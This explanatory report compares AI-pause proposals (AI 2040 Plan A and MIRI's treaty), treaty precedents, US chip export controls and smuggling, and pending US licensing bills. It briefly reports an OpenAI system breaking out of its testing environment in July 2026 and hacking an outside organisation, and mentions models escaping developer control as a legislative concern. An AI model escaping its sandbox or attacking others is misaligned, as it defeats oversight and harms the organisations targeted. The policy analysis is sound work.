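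*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, though data centres can still run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". All research on new models takes place in data centres where inspectors from several countries can see everything, and companies must publish their training methods, though not the finished models. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the two countries pause again and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

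Plan A therefore allows much more progress than MIRI's agreement. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The main reason is that its authors don't expect any deal to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of them, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is 6.7% a year, and the deal has a 47% chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040.

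### What Plan A assumes about Washington

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that America "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when it has reason to. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the assumption as the United States "acting optimally in the best interests of itself and the world". This assumption goes far beyond ordinary competence and covers presidents, Congress and agencies for more than a decade.

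The plan's numbers also depend on this assumption. Alexander reports that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because of customer records and because giant data centres are hard to hide. According to the estimate behind that figure, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range applies only "under competent US execution" of the plan. If American agencies were only average at this, the hidden share would presumably be larger. The authors think hidden compute is one of the two main ways the plan could fail.

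*Plan A* acknowledges this weakness. It describes how American government would work during the plan as especially uncertain, partly because the subject is outside its authors' expertise. Its suggestions for further work include reforms ranging from easier federal hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments. Total research transparency is partly a response to the problem of weak regulators. Kokotajlo worries that a regulator would consist of a few people who might lack expertise or come under the companies' influence. If companies publish their research, outside scientists can spot a dangerous experiment that the regulator misses. But a government would still have to force the companies to publish, and *Plan A* expects the leading ones to oppose the whole deal strongly. The scenario doesn't explain how Washington overcomes that opposition.

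### What each plan needs, and by when

Both proposals contain enough detail to work out what governments would have to do at each of the five steps from detection to enforcement:

| Step | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Leaders accept the danger before anyone trains a dangerous model; agencies already track groups of over 1,000 chips | Washington recognises by the 2028 election that it cannot control the race |
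| Decide | The US and China agree, then bring in nearly every other state; no date | A new president makes a deal with China in 2029 |
| Obtain legal power | National rules on training, chips and research, ready when the agreement takes effect | Power to halt training and direct chip sales from 2029, and later to make companies publish their methods |
| Build the means | Monitor the largest sites on day 1 and the smallest by year 2 | Find 98.5% of chips and install monitoring devices that need one to two years of development |
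| Enforce | For decades if necessary, with attacks on violators as a last resort | From 2029 to 2040, through at least two presidential elections |

Plan A's schedule is tightest at the start. A president who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to negotiate the deal, get the legal power and stop the training runs before superintelligence arrived in 2030. The monitoring devices take one to two years to develop, so someone would have to start on them by about 2028, before the government had decided to use them. A critic adds in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the powerful AI systems that might help enforce the deal will still be weak at that job when the deal has to begin.

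MIRI's agreement has no such date, but its first step is harder. Scher and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that governments must stop before it does. Leaders would therefore have to act without the kind of visible disaster that preceded the fastest American laws.

### How long treaties have taken

| Agreement | Start of the clock | Signed | In force | Total |
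|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | First scientific warning, June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Formal work on a treaty, 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Three-power talks, October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| New START | US and Russia agree to negotiate, April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 22 months |
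| Baruch Plan | US proposal, June 1946 | Never | Never | Stalled within 7 months |

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about them in 1974, but governments agreed on binding cuts only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments did not agree to phase them out until 1990. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, much as a few companies now make nearly all AI chips, which is encouraging for an AI treaty. But the largest CFC makers expected to sell substitutes, and an AI company under MIRI's agreement would have nothing comparable to sell in place of a better model.

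The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles the AI proposals more closely because it sends inspectors into private industry. MIRI's draft borrows its short-notice "challenge inspections". Negotiators took over twelve years to agree on a text, and another four years passed before it came into force. The United States was late in carrying it out. Congress passed the law applying it to American companies in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention took effect, and inspectors did not begin visiting American chemical plants until 2000.

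New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows that two rivals can negotiate a treaty with inspections in about a year. But it replaced START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate, and by 2009 the two countries had fifteen years of experience inspecting each other's missiles. An AI treaty would have nothing similar to build on. Even New START took 22 months from the start of talks to entry into force. At the rate METR measured, the length of task AI can manage would double five times in that period.

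In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, after almost five years of intermittent talks. They succeeded largely by leaving out underground tests, which they could not police without on-site inspections that they had failed to agree on. They could detect other tests from a distance. Governments in a hurry could similarly limit only the AI data centres that satellites can see, but both proposals rely on inspectors to learn what the chips inside are doing.

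The Baruch Plan is the most discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

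Alexander argues that China has more reason to accept a deal now, because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, though, and it chose to catch up. MIRI's draft avoids one of the old disputes by giving both the United States and China a veto on the executive council. But the council could then not act against either country, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating and on its own threats to stop it.

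### Getting a deal through Washington

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate approved the New START treaty eight months after it was signed. In 1999, it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, three years after President Clinton signed it.

An executive agreement is faster than a treaty. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses. Nixon used this route in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers, a close precedent for an AI pause, and the freeze took effect a little over four months after it was signed. The president can also make an executive agreement alone, and it can take effect on the day of signing. However, a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president can limit American armaments, and nobody has tested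 whether a large training run counts as an armament.

A deal that the president makes alone also does little to bind American companies. Congress would have to pass a law to make a training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP a crime. A president could try to use existing authority instead, but the companies would probably sue. The next president could also abandon the deal. President Obama made the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. Plan A has to survive at least two presidential elections. Treaties last longer on average, but they also end. Alexander notes that Russia suspended New START in 2023 and that the treaty expired in 2026.

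### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that if Plan A failed, the world would be in more danger than if nobody had tried it. The plan lets countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so that they can use safer but less efficient training methods. Davidson calls the extra computers "dry tinder" because, if the deal broke down, both sides could immediately use them all to race for superintelligence.

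Kokotajlo accepts that the problem is real. His rough guess is that ten times more compute makes AI research three times faster, and a hundred times more makes it ten times faster. By that guess, if the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year with the computers of 2029, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times as much compute, which is less time than Congress took to pass the Radio Act. The authors estimate a one in two chance of a serious breakdown in the first ten years.

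The scenario's remedy is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the rival's forces could quickly reach them. Each country would then wreck its own computers before the other could seize them, leaving both with the compute they had at the start. Both countries could also hold switches that disable the chips. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen's supplement on the plan's assumptions says that building more data centres is a good idea only if improving AI quickly has large benefits and both verification and this method of destruction are reliable.

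The last condition is doubtful, because a government would have to destroy machines that much of its economy depended on, in the middle of a crisis, when it had just stopped trusting the other side. Kokotajlo himself calls this a last resort that could crash the economy. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project lists that version among the few plans it considers competitive with its own, and says it would be easier to enforce. MIRI's agreement has a milder form of the same problem, since existing chips would remain in monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke out of the agreement could move quickly, whereas rebuilding destroyed chips and factories might take a decade or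 more.

Another participant in that discussion argued that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from discovering much more efficient training methods, which could make a superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The plan would also help cheaters by making companies publish their methods. One of Plan A's authors estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress under total research transparency, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. In return, outsiders would see about 90% of the information relevant to safety instead of none. Kokotajlo replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. MIRI's agreement does restrict research, but that requires governments to police what thousands of scientists work on.

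### Plans to have ready

MIRI answers doubts about political will by arguing that policies often look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible, and that governments will then need a worked-out agreement. Alexander defends Plan A in much the same way, and adds that it should serve as a "floor", meaning that anyone with a different plan for AI should have to show that it ends better. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the people who wrote Plan A gave it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Kokotajlo raised his own figure from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked an outside organisation. He was also encouraged when about a thousand AI company employees signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI down, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

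All four of the fastest American laws drew on existing drafts, which supports having a treaty text ready. But governments would still need to train inspectors and build monitoring devices, and that could take longer than the negotiations. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that governments should acquire the ability to halt training before they need it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) likewise finds that research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. MIRI lists steps that governments could take without any treaty, such as tracking chips, paying for trials of verification methods and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. These preparations seem to be the most useful parts of either plan, because they shorten the slowest steps and need much less political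 will than a pause.

Plan A compares less favourably with the alternatives than it first appears, because its headline estimate assumes that governments carry it out well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if they do so for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. It gives 50% to a "naive" slowdown, in which governments enforce harsh limits on compute but cannot tell safety research from research that makes AI more powerful. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that slowing down at all adds 30 percentage points and doing it skilfully adds another 45. The paper also says that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could be worse than none. A fair comparison would therefore set the alternatives against Plan A as the actual US government would carry it out, but nobody has published an estimate for that.

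Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about whether American rules or a deal with China should come first. He told Lawfare that he possibly regrets writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until the deal, because a deal is more likely once the United States has good rules at home. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Congress or the president could start regulating without waiting for China. Kokotajlo also argued that Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing the Americans would slow them too. If he is right, MIRI's six months is only the time China would need to catch up, and China might need much longer to pull ahead.

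## Export controls on AI chips as a test of enforcement

A government that wants to limit compute has to know where the chips are. No government has tried to count all of them, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced ones out of China, which means tracking chips through distributors, server makers and data centres in many countries. This is the longest-running effort to keep track of AI chips.

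The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It did not have to wait for Congress, because a 2018 law already let it require licences for exports that could harm national security. The law also exempted its rules from most of the public consultation that slows other American regulators. On August 26, 2022, officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two most powerful chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The order took effect at once, and a general rule followed six weeks later. In June 2026, the department used export controls against two AI models.

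### Writing the rules and closing the gaps

| Date | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on processing power and on the speed of links between chips | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links, the A800 from November 2022 and the H800 from 2023 |
| October 17, 2023 | New limits that ignore link speed; more countries covered | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to fit under them |
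| December 2, 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese companies had been stockpiling it for months |
| January 13, 2025 | "Diffusion rule" capping chip sales to most countries | The new administration dropped it on May 13, 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington relented in July 2025; China then restricted imports itself |
| September 29, 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended for a year that November, in a trade truce with China |
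| January 13, 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 | Effect on legal sales still unclear in April |
| June 2026 | A loophole for sales through third countries closed | |

The only account of the June change to hand is second-hand, from Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an NBC report.

BIS can write a rule in weeks, but it took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and another eighteen months to restrict the H20, and by then the chips were in China. In December 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the H800, DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

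The controls have had a gap from the start. A Chinese company can't import an H100 without a licence, but it can generally rent one in a foreign data centre. This was still legal in April 2026, three and a half years after the first rule. Senator Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were renting chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

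The diffusion rule was the closest the US government has come to counting AI chips worldwide. It let 18 allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with exceptions for data centre operators that accepted security and reporting conditions. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so the caps never applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was then relatively inactive well into 2026, with high staff turnover and slower licensing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

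### The agency's staff and money

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The figures come from congressional testimony by Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, and by Peters (2026), who heads its enforcement arm. They also come from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, and *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

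Funding for enforcement has lagged behind the chip rules. In March 2025, more than two years after the first rule, the White House budget office blocked about $20 million of the bureau's funds, over a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). The administration then asked for $303 million for 2026, but the bureau got $235 million. If Congress grants the 2027 request in full, the larger enforcement staff will start work about five years after the rules it is meant to enforce.

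These officials also police all other American exports with both civilian and military uses. BIS processed roughly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023, most of them unrelated to AI. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, though he gave no number. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

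Peters also told Congress that the fines are too low. The maximum is usually twice the value of the illegal sale. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler makes 50 cents to a dollar on each dollar of chips. If the authorities caught a quarter of the trade (Epoch AI's middle guess) and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be 50 cents per dollar of chips, and the smuggler would on average break even at worst. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but only for people American or allied police can reach.

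### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

Its researchers reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the number each sells in a year, and got 700,000. Both of those inputs came largely from journalists' interviews.

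The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's guess of 25% is based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first route also depends heavily on two unproven cases, Megaspeed and a larger one in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Together, the two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total.

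CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers simulated both shell companies that re-export small batches of chips and working cloud providers that smugglers set up as fronts to buy chips in bulk and send some to China. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is roughly the same, but it reuses part of the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs data offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Mismatches like this can have innocent causes, but this one is large, at $3.2 billion.

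### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company founded in Singapore in 2023. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation, which was still open in December 2026. Hanson reports in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (2026) that Commerce has also blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their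 names.

Nvidia says it has banned Megaspeed since June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth about $787 million, that November, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips may have come through a server maker that already had them. But Nvidia told Bloomberg that month that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no, which is hard to reconcile with a ban already five months old. It also said its checks had found everything in place. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited say they held no Megaspeed hardware.

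The case reached the Senate after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. On December 1, 2026, he told House investigators in writing that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said only that he had not *believed* Megaspeed was doing so, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". At the hearing he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

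That concession settles the general point but leaves the Megaspeed case open. Jensen Huang says Nvidia has complied with the law and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies the allegations, and a Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly where the missing chips are.

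Packed servers are hard to inspect. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said servers often sit packed for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Megaspeed stopped Nvidia from looking at some of them. Inspectors can also be misled about servers they can see. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reporting that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

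### Checking location from a distance

Several proposals would have chips report where they are. The strongest method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed, and the server times the round trip. If that takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$\frac{ct}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and in practice closer, because signals travel more slowly through cables. A late reply proves little, since the network may just be slow, and a chip that someone has unplugged doesn't reply at all. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, concludes that such a system is affordable, though not cheap, and would produce leads for inspectors to follow up in person. Its authors also think the method's shortcomings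 have had too little attention.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind on exported chips. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version of the bill that a House committee passed, also in March 2026, lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including a "periodic" audit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises this method because a smuggler who knows the audit date can move the evidence.

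The bill is not yet law. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In early December it was unclear whether the final text would include the chip provisions. If it does, and Congress keeps the committee's one-year deadline, the checks could begin as late as December 2027, 31 months after the bill's introduction and five years after the first chip rule. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. At that pace, it would grow about elevenfold over those 31 months.

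### What carries over to a treaty

Export controls have made a difference even though the agency enforcing them is thinly staffed. Buyers in China pay a large premium for banned chips, and Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The total smuggled stock was about as large as what one American company, xAI, owned. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks. China caused some of the shortage itself by restricting H20 imports, but the controls probably explain a good part of it. This is a fair result for a policy meant to slow a rival down, given that the agency's budget is smaller than the price of one Megaspeed shipment.

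A treaty has a much smaller margin for error. Plan A estimated that China could hide at most 1.4% of the world's AI compute if the United States did its job well. Epoch AI's range for smuggling works out at 1.3% to 7% of the world's compute, so only the very bottom of that range would meet Plan A's standard. The MIRI scheme, which would look for groups of 17 chips, would require a far stricter standard.

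One objection is that export controls are an unfair test, because China is working against them. Selling a banned chip is legal inside China, and CNAS found 132 listings for such chips on Chinese online marketplaces. Under a treaty, Chinese police could shut those dealers down, and inspectors could enter data centres that BIS agents can't enter now. This would help a great deal against private smugglers, but much less if the Chinese government itself were cheating. Much of what researchers know about smuggling comes from dealers who have to advertise for customers, which a secret state project would not do.

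Even willing governments would need matching laws, as the Megaspeed case suggests. Singapore's police joined the American inspection and then found nothing to charge under their own law. Governments would also have to account for the chips that smugglers have already moved. A Chinese company that declared these chips would be admitting to the United States government how it got them, so an honest count would probably require the United States to promise first not to punish the owners.

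## Bills that would license the most powerful models

A licensing law bars a company from training or releasing a model until a government approves it, while export controls limit which chips the company can buy. If officials are slow, new models have to wait for approval. Governments therefore have to act quickly only once, to bring the law into effect before a dangerous model exists. After that, a slow regulator deprives the public of useful products but doesn't expose it to untested ones, provided that nobody evades the law.

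### From definition to appeal

A licensing law first has to define which models it covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, would not have required a licence for each model, but it included the sort of definitions such a law needs. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fell on developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the compute threshold would have to drop to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP within two years to keep covering equally capable models.

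The regulator's standard in the July text was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The text defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident counted only if the model had helped make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. There is no agreed way to estimate the probability of such an incident, so officials would have to rely heavily on judgment.

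Next, somebody tests the model, and an official approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. A lot depends on what happens if the tests run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan from OpenAI under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the public would again bear the risk of a slow regulator. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

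A company that is refused a licence can appeal, usually to a federal court in the end. The law needs rules on whether the model stays off the market during the appeal, and on when a modified model needs a new assessment. The July text gave officials 180 days to define a "substantial modification", and listed adding a feature and releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as examples.

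AI companies once supported this kind of law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and others, including some at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed government safety standards and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

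Binding rules also have support outside the companies. In 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme. Developers that did not comply could not have deployed their models and would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, also provided for a plan to recommend licensing requirements based on the test results. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

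### The three bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to test or audit developers.

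| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Model must meet government standards |
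| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Any release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases; development that exceeds set limits |
| Start | July version: rules due in 180 days, company safety plans in a year | | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| New staff | A regulator to approve and supervise private testers | A regulator to decide on approvals | A regulator and its own testers |
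| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. But a rule tied to release may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and such a model could still escape or speed up development of the next one. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. CAISI could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

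The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, called the July version "a visibility bill at heart", although that version also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency powers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). At that rate, the smallest company in the top category would lose about a fifth of its revenue. A company taking in $50 billion a year would lose less than 1%, and might prefer paying the fines to complying.

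None of the three bills is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published its text on December 2, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

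### An 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months, or about 548 days, after it became law. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the number of doublings in that period is

$$\frac{548}{131} \approx 4.2,$$

and the length of task that AI can manage would grow about 18-fold. If officials designed tests on the day the law passed for models that could manage ten-hour tasks, they would first apply them to models that could manage 180-hour tasks, which is more than a month of full-time work. At the slower rate of 196 days, the growth would be sevenfold. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it may have, there would be more than eight doublings.

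If the bill also took a year to pass Congress, the whole delay would be 30 months, with about seven doublings and a 125-fold increase. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. But shortening it would not help much if nobody was ready to do the testing. The first American car safety standards took effect about sixteen months after the 1966 act, and they covered a product that engineers had understood for decades.

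The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first 18 months, however, the Secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies to say when a halt was necessary, so the evidence would have to come from voluntary tests, whistleblowers or a visible accident. The power would be most useful after an accident, because officials could act without waiting for Congress, but it would do less to prevent the first one.

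### CAISI's people, money and access

CAISI is small for the work these bills imply. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, and press reports have put its staff at a few dozen people. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, doesn't license anything, yet it has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI also needs companies' permission to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024, and in June 2026 the president ordered a wider system of federal reviews, which were also voluntary.

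The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff. If CAISI placed ten evaluators at each of six companies, it would need 60 specialists, plus staff to write standards and review the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, but it has well over two thousand other employees to support them. The ordinary federal pay scale also ends just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that.

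A House draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times what Congress set aside in 2024, but an authorisation only permits spending, and a separate law has to provide the money. The export control bureau, for example, got much less for 2026 than the administration had requested. Fees on developers would be a more reliable source. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and the agency used the fees to hire reviewers and became much faster.

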